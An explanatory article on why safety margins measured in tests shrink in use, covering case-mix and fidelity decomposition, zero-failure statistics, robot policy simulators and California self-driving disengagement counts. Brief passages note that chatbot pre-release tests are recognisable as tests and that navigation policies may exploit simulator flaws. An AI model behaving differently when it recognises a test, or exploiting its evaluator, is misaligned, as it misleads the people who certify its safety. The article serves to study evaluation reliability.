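# Why safety margins measured in sandboxes tend to erode in deployment

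## What a safety margin is and how a test can misstate it

Makers of self-driving cars, robots, malware detectors and AI models test their systems before release, and regulators often rely on the results. Most of this testing takes place away from real consequences, in simulators, on benchmarks, or under a supervisor who can step in. In use, the system often fails more than the tests implied. For example, hundreds of American hospitals run a model from the software supplier Epic that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) cites a check by other researchers who found that the model did "substantially worse" in practice than the vendor had claimed.

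Such gaps have several causes that call for different remedies. Distinguishing these causes requires a few terms, which are easiest to explain with an example simpler than software.

If the compressed-air tank in a home garage is rated for 10 bar and engineers find that a test specimen bursts at 15, the margin is 5 bar or, as a ratio, a safety factor of 1.5. Engineers call this a deterministic margin. NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, also describes a probabilistic margin, which is based on the chance that load exceeds strength. The probabilistic margin suits a population of tanks better because some owners overfill their tanks and some tanks rust, so load and strength both vary. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Safety Margins Action Plan* (2007) uses the same model for reactors. Load and strength each have a range of possible values, and the margin is smaller when load is more likely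 to exceed strength.

Software has no bursting pressure, so its margin has to be measured by its failures. Here, a **safety margin** is the distance between how often (or how badly) a system fails and the most that would be tolerable. Usage varies even among nuclear engineers. An OECD text gives examples in which the term means the distance from the regulator's limit to the point where a barrier stops working. For failure rates, the useful distance is instead between the system's actual rate and the limit.

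A **sandbox** is any test setting separated from real consequences, such as a simulator, a benchmark environment, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence) or, in a looser sense, a supervised trial. In the tank example, this is the maker's test bay. The **field** is the conditions in which people actually use the system, here the garages. **Case mix** is how often each kind of situation comes up, in the test or in the field. Technicians in the bay might overfill one tank in ten, while overfilling might be much more common in garages with sticking valves. Software engineers call the field's case mix the operational profile.

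**Fidelity** is how closely the test environment's response matches that of the real one in the same situation. Suppose a new tank survives 13 bar in the test bay, but a rusty one bursts at 13 bar in a garage. The bay then has poor fidelity for overfilling, no matter how many overfilled tanks the technicians test.

### Splitting the gap between test and field

Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, write the failure rate of a self-driving car as a sum over kinds of traffic scenario:

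failure rate = Σ (how common situation *i* is) × (how often the system fails in situation *i*)

This is the law of total probability, which applies to more than cars. Nuclear analysts do much the same when they multiply the expected frequency of each accident sequence by the chance of damage in that sequence and add the products.

Suppose a system meets only easy and hard cases, and the highest tolerable failure rate is 1%. In the test, 90% of cases are easy and the system fails in 0.1% of them; the other 10% are hard and it fails in 2% of them. Its overall failure rate in the test is 0.09% plus 0.20%, or 0.29%. In the field, 30% of cases are hard, and the system fails in 4% of them, twice the rate in the test.

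| | Hard cases | Failures in easy cases | Failures in hard cases | Overall failure rate | Margin below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 10% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.29% | 0.71 points |
| Field case mix, test failure rates | 30% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.67% | 0.33 points |
| Field case mix, field failure rates | 30% | 0.1% | 4% | 1.27% | −0.27 points |

The change in case mix more than halves the margin but leaves the system within the limit. The lapse in fidelity then pushes it over the limit. Counted this way, case mix accounts for 0.38 percentage points of the total 0.98-point gap and fidelity for 0.60.

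Those shares depend on the order of the steps. If the analyst raises the failure rate in hard cases first and then changes the mix, fidelity accounts for only 0.20 points and case mix for 0.78. The order matters because 0.40 points of the gap arise only when hard cases are both more common and more dangerous than in the test. Demographers had the same problem when comparing death rates between populations of different ages. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) recounts that the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published two conventions for handling it in 1955. One averages the weights of the two populations, which here would give 0.58 points to case mix and 0.40 to fidelity. The other reports the joint effect as a separate third term. Neither is more correct, so a statement such as "most of the gap was case mix" is hard to interpret without knowing which convention was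 used.

The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. If only the mix of cases is wrong, an evaluator who knows how common each situation is in the field can correct for it by reweighting the existing results. If the test lacks fidelity, the evaluator needs new observations from the field or a better simulator. In an example from Cai and colleagues, a model trained on West Virginia census data to predict whether a person has a job was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. If Maryland just has a larger share of the kinds of people the model already predicted poorly, its makers can reweight the West Virginia data and refit the model. If people of the same description are employed at different rates in the two states, the makers need new data from Maryland or more facts about each person.

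Cai and colleagues also add a term, missing from the two-way split, for cases that are common in the field but rare or absent in the original data. If a situation never came up in the test, an evaluator has no test failure rate to reweight and cannot check how faithful the test was by comparing that situation in the test and in the field. The only option is to collect such cases.

Averages also conceal which cases get worse. In the worked example, easy cases fail no more often in the field than in the test, and the entire loss of fidelity falls on the hard ones. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) starts from the same two-way split, then searches for subgroups whose results have worsened by more than a threshold set in advance by a domain expert. Researchers have measured versions of the split for malware detectors and chatbots. For chatbots, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues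 find in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that most pre-release tests are both unrepresentative of real use and recognisable as tests.

### Tests that understate safety

A test can also understate the safety margin. Suppose hard cases make up half of a test but only 10% of cases in the field. With the original failure rates, the system fails in 1.05% of test cases and 0.29% of field cases. It exceeds the 1% limit in the test but meets it in the field with 0.71 percentage points to spare.

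Scenario-based testing of self-driving cars, as Zhao and colleagues describe it, deliberately picks dangerous situations so that engineers don't have to wait for them to occur on the road. This may be a sensible way to find faults, but the raw score doesn't estimate the failure rate in traffic. The number of faults found is no better a guide. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, so a team could fix many of them and make its users hardly any safer.

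A low-fidelity simulator can also understate safety by producing crashes that would never happen on a road. Zhao and colleagues regard these false alarms as perhaps tolerable and missed hazards as catastrophic. That ranking seems right for a regulator, but it is less obviously right when a false alarm keeps a system off the road even though it would have been safer than the drivers it replaces.

### When a test finds no failures

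The failure rates so far have been exact, but real tests only estimate them from samples. In an invented example from Zhao and colleagues, 500 scenarios on the road produce 17 near-misses (3.4%), while 2,000 simulated ones produce 45 (2.25%). Part of that gap may be chance in either sample, and part may arise because the simulator is easier than the road. More runs reduce the sampling error but don't make the simulator more realistic. In the example, doubling the simulated runs still doesn't show, at 95% confidence, that the simulated and road rates are within two percentage points of each other. Only improving the simulator does.

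When failures are rare, a small sample will usually contain none. A rule of thumb called the **rule of three** says that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) takes the rule from a 1983 paper by the statistician James Hanley and explains its derivation. If the system fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the largest failure rate that would still produce no failures at least one time in twenty. For *n* above 30, the answer is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

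Eypasch, a surgeon, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with these results ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series.

*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) explains that the 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a clean record would have had at most a 5% chance of occurring. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of lying below the bound, which would also require a prior belief about the rate. The bound, 3/*n*, is also not an estimate of the rate. Drug-safety rules use it to assign a frequency to side effects discovered only after a medicine is on sale, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this frequency can be higher than the real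 one, which is another way for a test to understate safety.

Certifying the 1% limit in the worked example would take about 300 trials without a failure. The strength of this evidence depends on assumptions that testers often leave unstated.

The 1% bound assumes that the trials are independent. If the 300 trials are 30 questions, each worded ten ways, and the system treats all ten wordings alike, the bound is nearer 10%. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers software that repeatedly decides, during a single drive, whether to allow a car's planned manoeuvre. Consecutive decisions concern nearly the same traffic, so independence is "only approximate, at best".

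The failure rate must also stay constant, though a software update can change it, and the testers must notice failures when they happen. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug caused no serious harm to ask how thoroughly and for how long the investigators looked for it.

Finally, the trials must have the same mix of cases as the field, and the test must be faithful. In the worked example, the test's failure rate is 0.29%, so about two in five runs of 300 trials would contain no failures. The tester would then conclude that the rate is below 1%, which is true in the test but not in the field, where it is 1.27%. The problem is worse for hand-picked test sets when failures cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that when a small language model, gpt-oss-20b, was given variants of a school maths problem, about 82% of its failures occurred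 when one number in the question had a particular value. A test set without that value would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

Even when every assumption holds, a clean test result gives little evidence about very rare harms. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far such a result should move an evaluator who is undecided between a worrying harm rate and one half as large. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, a clean result cuts the odds of the worrying rate about fourteenfold if that rate is 1 in 100, but by less than a quarter if it is 1 in 1,000. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size can settle questions about common harms but not rare ones, which seems fairer than calling them worthless.

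All this is a reason to measure a margin from the upper bound on the failure rate rather than the best guess. Nuclear engineers already do something similar. Yu, Zhang and Labeau (2026) describe a standard method that measures the margin from an upper bound on the load, commonly one that covers 95% of possible values with 95% confidence.

### Three things people call erosion

People tend to say that a system's safety margin has eroded when the system does worse in use than in testing. That can happen in three ways, and the margin shrinks in only one of them.

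Sometimes the measured margin never existed outside the test. The system in the worked example exceeds the tolerable rate from its first day in the field, despite a margin of 0.71 points in the test. Epic's sepsis model looks like another case, although a comparison with the vendor's claims cannot by itself rule out some later decline.

A real margin can also shrink after release. Suppose the failure rates from the test hold in the field, so that the system starts at 0.67%, but users come to rely on it for harder work until half the cases are hard. The overall failure rate rises to 1.05% even though the system hasn't changed. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency wrote about the erosion of safety margins through changes to the system itself. Operators raise a reactor's power, extend its life or leave fuel in for longer. Each step can satisfy every regulation, but together they may reduce the margin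 by more than the sum of their separate effects. An evaluator needs a field measurement from soon after release to tell whether a margin shrank or never existed, and often nobody has taken one.

In the remaining case, the measure never tracked safety. Kaur takes this point from medicine, where a substitute measure, such as a laboratory reading, supports a claim about patients' health only if it predicts their health. Salako and Muhammad discuss a driving monitor that can fail by missing a hazard or by intervening when there was none. A coarse log may record only that it failed. If needless interventions fall from eight to two while missed hazards rise from two to four, the logged total drops from ten failures to six, even though the car has become more dangerous. Salako and Muhammad find that even cautious use of such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. More trials, a more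 realistic mix of cases or a better simulator would make the total more precise, but it would still combine the two kinds of failure.

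## Robot control policies scored in simulation and on hardware

Robot arms allow an unusually direct check on fidelity. Researchers can copy a real tabletop into a simulator and run **paired trials**, in which the same system faces the same situation once in the test environment and once in reality. This keeps the case mix fixed, so any remaining gap comes from fidelity or chance. Paired trials still don't fully reproduce deployment, because the real-world trial normally takes place in a laboratory.

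A **policy** here is the program that turns camera images and an instruction into movements of the robot arm. Many recent policies are large neural networks called vision-language-action models (VLAs), which learn mainly from recordings of people steering real robots. Testing them on hardware is slow. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) mentions one policy whose evaluation took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of labour.

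Roboticists call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the **reality gap**. The phrase goes back at least to 1995, when Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey used it in the title of a paper on evolving robot controllers in simulation.

### From camera to contact

Small flaws in a simulator's images can greatly affect a policy's score. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of two real robot set-ups. One policy, Octo-Base, never picked up a simulated coke can when the simulated arm had its original colours, but succeeded in 29% of trials with one of the recoloured arms. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success on hardware fell from 29% to zero. A second policy, RT-1-X, had been less sensitive to colour in the simulator, and its success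 on hardware fell only from 76% to 52%. In this case, the simulator had exposed a real weakness that trials with an ordinary arm would have missed.

A simulator represents how the motors carry out a policy's commands with stiffness and damping values, which determine how hard each joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it resists motion. When Li and colleagues copied these values from the real robot's controller, the simulated arm strayed from the real arm's path and missed the can. They got a better match by searching for values that made the simulated arm retrace recorded movements of the real one. Real motors also change during use. Zhou and colleagues ran one policy 450 times on a drawer-opening task and saw its success rate drop after about eight hours. They attributed the drop to overheating, which a simulation doesn't reproduce unless someone models the heat.

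What happens when the gripper touches an object depends on friction, mass and centre of mass, which are tedious to measure for every object. Li and colleagues looked up typical densities, sometimes by asking GPT-4, and assigned friction according to material. They also had to change the method for calculating contact because the original one let the gripper sink into objects. SIMPLER leaves out cloth and liquids, which are harder to simulate.

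In *POLARIS* (2026), Jain, Zhang and colleagues concluded that images caused most of the disagreement between their simulator and reality. Their preprint, *PolaRiS* (2025), describes the experiment behind this conclusion. When the policy saw real images but the real arm moved only to positions the simulated arm had reached, performance didn't drop. When the policy saw simulated images while its commands drove the real arm, and the simulated arm copied the real arm's positions, performance fell by about 25% across three tasks.

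The experiment used a single policy, and it doesn't fully isolate the effect of the images. The gripper touched real objects in the first condition, but in the second the researchers judged success by what happened to simulated objects. Some of the 25% could therefore come from differences in contact rather than appearance.

Other evidence suggests that contact errors matter less for simple tasks, at least for comparing policies. Li and colleagues varied a can's mass, the gripper's friction and the friction in a cabinet's joints. Success rates changed by up to 15%, but the policies' ranking hardly changed. Jain and colleagues varied friction and mass by 20% and the strength of the motor controllers by 10%. Every policy scored lower, but their ranking again changed little. Both teams worked mostly with rigid objects, whose contacts are the easiest to simulate, so these results don't extend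 to folding laundry or pouring water.

### Ranking policies and estimating their level

Wrong physics can thus shift every score while preserving the order. The two usual measures of agreement cannot detect such a shift.

The **Pearson correlation**, *r*, measures how closely the simulated and real scores follow a straight line. If policy *i* has real success rate *Rᵢ* and simulated success rate *Sᵢ*, and R̄ and S̄ are the averages over all policies, then

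r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and 0 when there is no linear relation.

Li and colleagues introduced the **mean maximum rank violation** (MMRV), which measures how badly a simulator misorders policies. When the simulator puts two policies in the wrong order, the size of the mistake is the difference between their real success rates. MMRV takes the largest mistake involving each policy and averages these over all the policies. A score of zero means the simulator made no ranking mistakes, and swapping two policies with nearly equal real success rates raises the score only slightly.

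Suppose a simulator overstates the success of four policies by the same amount:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| B | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| C | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| D | 65% | 95% | 30 points |

Each policy scores as far above or below the average in simulation as it does on hardware, so *r* is 1. The policies rank in the same order in both settings, so MMRV is 0. Yet policy D fails in 5% of simulated trials and 35% of real ones. If the highest tolerable failure rate were 10%, D would appear to be 5 percentage points under the limit in simulation but would be 25 points over it on hardware.

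If the simulator also swapped the scores of C and D, the correlation would fall to 0.8. MMRV would rise to 0.075, because C and D would each have a worst mistake of 15 points and the other two would have none. The average overstatement would still be 30 points.

Li and colleagues want a simulator to preserve the relative performance of policies, not to reproduce their real success rates. Relative performance is enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a policy, but a regulator applying a fixed limit needs the real success rate. Estimating that rate takes at least some hardware trials, whose results can be combined with the simulated scores using statistical methods.

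### How well the rankings held up

Li and colleagues ran over 1,500 paired evaluations of SIMPLER on two types of robot and eight families of tasks. On the larger robot, correlations averaged about 0.92 over three of these families. The coke-can task shows what such a figure can conceal:

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92.0% | 71.0% | −21.0 points |
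| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% | −12.0 points |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% | +0.4 points |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% | −19.3 points |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% | −12.3 points |
| RT-1, start of training | 13.3% | 2.7% | −10.6 points |

Simulated and real success rates have a correlation of 0.98, although the simulated rates are 12 points lower on average. The policy with the best simulated score ranked third on hardware. MMRV is still low, at 0.031, because the top three policies were within seven points of each other on hardware. Li and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between simulated and real results for three of the six policies.

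Agreement between simulated and real success rates depended on making the whole scene look realistic. In the drawer tasks, the rates differed by 27 points on average before any visual matching. Pasting in a photograph of the real background and recolouring the drawer and the arm cut the difference to 14 points, but recolouring them without adding the photograph raised it to 33. Li and colleagues suspect that a scene with mismatched parts disrupts a policy more than a uniformly artificial scene does.

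SIMPLER's rankings were less reliable for newer policies. Zhou and colleagues compared six policies in SIMPLER and on real robots, with 50 trials per policy and task. The simulated results sometimes matched the real ones well, as in opening a drawer. But a policy called Open-π0 did very badly at putting an eggplant in a sink in simulation and often succeeded on a real robot, so a developer relying on the simulator would have discarded it.

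*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (June 2026) tested five newer policies on nine tabletop tasks, with 11,800 trials across three simulators and 1,115 on a real arm. The researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the layout of objects, the wording of instructions or the objects themselves. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.79 for REALM, 0.73 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. For reworded instructions, SIMPLER's correlation was only 0.09.

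Those figures come from only five policies, so they are less precise than the number of trials suggests. If the policies were a random sample, a single correlation of 0.79 would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.3 to nearly 1. Narrowing that interval much would require more policies, because more trials would only make each policy's score more accurate. The study cautions against reading the result as a definitive ranking of simulators.

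Its findings on what makes policies fail are more useful for safety. On the real arm, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most, followed by changes in layout. REALM reproduced that order. In VLA-Arena, layout changes hurt performance most by far and unfamiliar objects much less, so a tester relying on it would have looked for the wrong weakness. SIMPLER had no test with unfamiliar objects, so reweighting its results could not have covered the condition that hurt performance most on the real arm.

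In the same study, researchers replaced a banana in one REALM task with five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. Success rates changed, but the order of the policies didn't. The researchers conclude that a simulator's overall realism matters more for ranking policies than an exact match of objects. The choice of object evidently does matter for estimating a policy's success rate.

### Practice in the simulator

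PolaRiS turns short videos of a real scene into a three-dimensional simulated copy. Unlike SIMPLER, it can show the view from a camera on the robot's moving wrist, which many newer policies require. Jain and colleagues compared five policies in six such scenes, using 600 real trials and over 93,000 simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.83.

Even with realistic rendering, the policies' simulated scores correlated too weakly with their real ones to rank the policies. The researchers therefore trained each policy briefly on a mixture of 90% real and 10% simulated data. The simulated data came from about 350 demonstrations in 15 other scenes, so the policies could adapt to the simulator's appearance without training on the test tasks. A few hundred training steps improved the correlation substantially, but training for too long made it worse.

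*A Practical Recipe* found a similar pattern in REALM, although its training data came from the test tasks. Light training raised the average correlation from 0.79 to 0.88 and lowered MMRV from 0.030 to 0.015. Ten demonstrations per task worked best. With twenty, the simulator still ranked policies reasonably well, but it reproduced their real weaknesses less accurately than with no extra training. The researchers think the policies had begun to memorise the tasks and so reacted less to changes such as a reworded instruction. A safety tester relying on the simulator would then miss failures that still occur on hardware.

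The extra training also makes it less clear what counts as a paired trial. In the 2026 PolaRiS results, the policies tested in simulation had received it and those tested on hardware had not. Jain and colleagues argue that this is acceptable as long as a fixed procedure links each real policy to its simulated counterpart. This is a sensible way to rank policies, but the simulated failures come from a slightly different policy than the one a customer would receive. Jain and colleagues also say there is "lots of room for improvement" in matching the policies' level of performance on hardware.

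### Which way the error runs

Many of these errors make robots look worse in simulation than they are. SIMPLER understated the performance of most policies on the larger robot. Google DeepMind's robotics team found the same with a different kind of simulator, built on the company's video-generating model Veo. It predicts what the robot's cameras would see during a planned movement. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports more than 1,600 real trials with eight versions of a policy. The simulator ranked the versions accurately but predicted lower success rates than the team measured on hardware.

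A likely reason is that these policies learned from real robots, so the simulator was the unfamiliar environment. The bias can reverse when a policy is trained and tested in the same simulator. Jain and colleagues trained and tested their policies on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, but on real robots the same set ranged from poor to good. LIBERO's tasks aren't copies of the real ones, so this isn't a clean measure of fidelity. Still, anyone who used the benchmark score to estimate real success would have badly overrated the weaker policies. Li and colleagues also cite research on robot navigation in which policies trained in simulation may exploit the simulator's flaws.

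The source of a policy's training data doesn't fully explain the gap between its simulated and real scores. Octo-Base learned from real data, yet on SIMPLER's smaller robot it put an eggplant in a basket in 43% of simulated trials and only 23% of real ones. A standard correction for pessimism would have raised the simulated estimate and made it less accurate.

### Task success and harm

SIMPLER, PolaRiS and the 2026 comparison all measure whether a robot completes its task. None compares simulation with hardware on how often the robot hits something, presses too hard or breaks a safety constraint. Their results are therefore weak evidence about a safety margin for injuries or damage, because a robot can put a cup in the right place after knocking over a glass, or fail harmlessly by never reaching the cup.

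PolaRiS awards partial credit for reaching, lifting and placing an object. When the task is to scrub a frying pan, a policy gets full marks for moving the sponge into the pan, whether or not it scrubs. The listed scoring steps include no deduction for collisions.

These studies do include some incidental evidence about damage. Li and colleagues report in a footnote that operators stopped testing the least-trained version of RT-1 on real drawers after two trials because they feared it would damage the robot. The results table lists its real-world success rate as zero. In simulation, the same policy completed the full set of drawer trials and scored 14%, but that score does not show whether it would have damaged a real robot.

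Zhou and colleagues' automated test station, which runs real robots with little supervision, also records damage separately from performance. During 50 trials of the eggplant task, many attempts ended in motor failure after the arm struck its surroundings too hard. The system repeated those attempts and excluded the originals from the success rate. This makes sense for measuring skill, and the station reports motor resets separately. But a reader who saw only the success rate would miss the motor failures, which matter most for safety.

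Google DeepMind's team searched for dangerous behaviour by using an image-editing model to add hazards to pictures of real scenes. They chose cases in which the robot had to use the image to interpret an ambiguous request. For example, it might be told to pick up a bottle when several were in view and at least one was unsafe to handle. The team ran the policy in the Veo simulator, found potentially unsafe behaviour and reproduced examples of it with a real robot. This is safer than starting with knives and people on a real workbench. Reproducing an example confirms that the hazard is real, but to estimate how often it would cause harm, the team would also need to know how common such scenes are in use and how many dangerous movements the simulator fails to predict.

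## Disengagement counts in California's self-driving car tests

Testing a self-driving car in traffic avoids most of the fidelity problems of a robot simulator, because the roads and pedestrians are real. The test differs from deployment mainly in having a **safety driver**, a person in the vehicle who takes over when needed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) published counts of these takeovers for more than a decade, and many people read them as a measure of safety. The DMV ended the practice in April 2026.

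### What companies had to report

California legalised testing in 2012, and the DMV issued rules for tests with a driver in 2014. Rules for cars with nobody at the wheel followed in 2018, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Every company with a testing permit had to file a yearly report. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the report included the date, place and cause of each disengagement, the vehicle involved, and the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month.

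*Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a switch out of autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. The driver decided on the spot whether to take over, and the company then decided whether the takeover met the definition.

The DMV gave companies no set list of causes to choose from. Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) analysed the 2022 and 2023 reports in *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation. Human drivers started 86% of the disengagements, some purely out of caution. Only 4% of the reports contained a distinct description of what happened. According to *Autonomous Vehicles*, Tesla claimed no disengagements in the first round of reports,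 which ran to November 2015, and supplied no other data.

### Why not count deaths?

Deaths would be a more direct measure of safety, but test fleets drive too little to show that their death rate is low. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far they would have to go. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If *F* is this rate per mile, the rule of three gives the distance *n* that a car must cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers:

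n ≈ 3 / F = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths, which would take the same fleet about 400 years.

Fewer test miles are needed when the event is more frequent. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so the same formula gives 3.9 million miles without an injury or 1.6 million without a crash. Disengagements are even more frequent, with dozens a year in a large test fleet, so their rate is easy to measure precisely. But that rate indicates crash risk only if disengagements and crashes are related in a known way.

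Even 275 million clean miles with a safety driver would establish only the safety of the car and driver together.

### From annual report to ranking

Dividing a company's miles by its disengagements gives a single number that looks like a score. Claims Journal reported the figures for 2019, when 62 companies drove nearly 2.9 million autonomous miles. In the year to November 2025, companies drove over 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The campaign group Consumer Watchdog calculated that year's company figures from DMV data in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*.

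| Reporting year | Company | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Waymo | 13,219 | 0.076 |
| 2019 | Cruise | 12,221 | 0.082 |
| 2019 | Zoox | about 1,700 | about 0.59 |
| 2019 | Apple | 118 | 8.5 |
| 2025 | Zoox | 60,682 | 0.016 |
| 2025 | Waymo | 19,234 | 0.052 |
| 2025 | Nuro | 646 | 1.55 |

Waymo's lower disengagement rate than Cruise's in 2019 could easily be due to chance. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* reports 110 disengagements for Waymo in 1.45 million miles. If disengagements occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from about 0.062 to 0.091 per 1,000 miles, which includes Cruise's 0.082. The 2025 gap between Zoox, with 20 disengagements, and Waymo, with 174, is too large for chance to explain, but it doesn't show that Zoox's cars were safer.

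Tesla reported a single 12-mile autonomous drive in 2019, with no disengagements. A car that averages one disengagement every five miles could also complete a drive that short without any.

The companies had helped make the disengagement rate popular. When the 2018 figures came out, Waymo published a chart of its falling rate and wrote that a lower rate "shows that our cars are getting better" at handling varied situations. A year later, according to Claims Journal, Waymo said the metric gave no "relevant insights" into its system's capabilities. Cruise's co-founder Kyle Vogt called it a myth that disengagements meaningfully signal whether a car is ready for commercial use. Jim McPherson, a lawyer specialising in self-driving vehicles, found some of these objections valid and others "disingenuous", because the companies weren't adequately explaining each disengagement.

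### What moves the figure besides safety

Drivers differ in how soon they take over. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that the disengagement rate may fall as drivers come to trust a car more, even if the system hasn't changed. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by the rate creates an "odd incentive", because drivers feel pressure over whether to intervene. A driver who hesitates lowers the company's rate but makes the test more dangerous.

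The invented rates below, per 100,000 miles, show how this can mislead. A dangerous error is one that would cause a crash if nobody took over, and the drivers catch all of them.

| | Dangerous errors | Precautionary takeovers | Total disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 | 8 | 10 | 10,000 |
| Drivers relax | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20,000 |
| Drivers relax and software gets worse | 3 | 2 | 5 | 20,000 |
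| Software improves but new drivers are cautious | 1 | 14 | 15 | 6,667 |

The score doubles when the drivers relax, whether the software stays the same or the number of dangerous errors it makes rises by 50%. The score falls by a third when the software makes half as many dangerous errors.

Companies also choose where to test. Drivers usually intervene less on highways and in less populated areas. In 2019, Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also drove in suburbs. Such differences in case mix can also reverse a trend within one company. Suppose a car disengages 4 times per 100,000 miles in suburbs and 20 times in a city, and a tenth of its miles are in the city. Its overall rate is 5.6. The next year, engineers cut both rates by a quarter, to 3 and 15, but the company moves half its testing into the city. The overall rate rises to 9, although the car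 has improved in both places. Waymo made a similar point when it was still promoting its rate, saying that entering new territory brings new disengagements and that finding them is useful.

Companies didn't have to report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. Waymo reported about 3.3 million test miles for 2025, but it drove 61.5 million miles in total between 2023 and September 2025, according to the California State Assembly. Once a company moves its proven cars into service, its test figures may come mostly from new software, vehicles or areas, and so look worse.

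The definition also left room for interpretation. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found it too imprecise to produce uniform reports of all the disengagements that mattered for safety. Khan and colleagues describe an earlier study of 159,840 disengagements between 2014 and 2018. Its researchers set aside about 147,000 of them, or 92%, because the two companies that filed them had used the label "operator takeover" for every disengagement started by a human. An industry average for those years would mostly reflect those two companies' reporting habits.

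Even official accounts of the definition differ. The regulation required companies to report takeovers needed for safe operation. Yet the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". Official wording could therefore have supported both a company that reported only the takeovers it judged necessary and one that reported them all.

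Finally, safety drivers prevent some of the crashes that would reveal how dangerous a car is. Fortune (2016) reported that safety drivers had kept Google's cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, from causing an accident 13 times. Kalra and Paddock count 11 crashes for Google's fleet between 2009 and 2015, so the drivers may have prevented about as many crashes as the fleet had.

To estimate how often a car would crash without a safety driver, an evaluator needs to know what share of takeovers prevented a crash, which the DMV didn't publish. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* cites simulations by Google and Waymo in which about one in five takeovers started by the driver would otherwise have ended in a collision. Waymo's 2019 rate works out at 7,600 disengagements per 100 million miles, compared with 190 reported crashes for human drivers. If one in five of those disengagements had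 prevented a crash, the cars alone would have crashed about eight times as often as people. If the share were one in 40, the rates would match. Neither calculation is an estimate of Waymo's safety, because the one-in-five figure leaves out disengagements started by the car, and some of the simulated collisions may have been too minor for anyone to report. But they show that the same disengagement rate can be reassuring or alarming, depending on the share of takeovers that prevented a crash.

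### Do disengagements predict crashes?

The evidence on this is thin. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched crash records with disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 and found 41 crashes that involved a disengagement. Drivers had taken over as a precaution in 19 of these (46%), and another 16 disengagements (39%) were reactions to a reckless road user nearby. None resulted from a fault in the car's perception, hardware or software. The companies' annual reports omitted some disengagements that appeared in the crash records.

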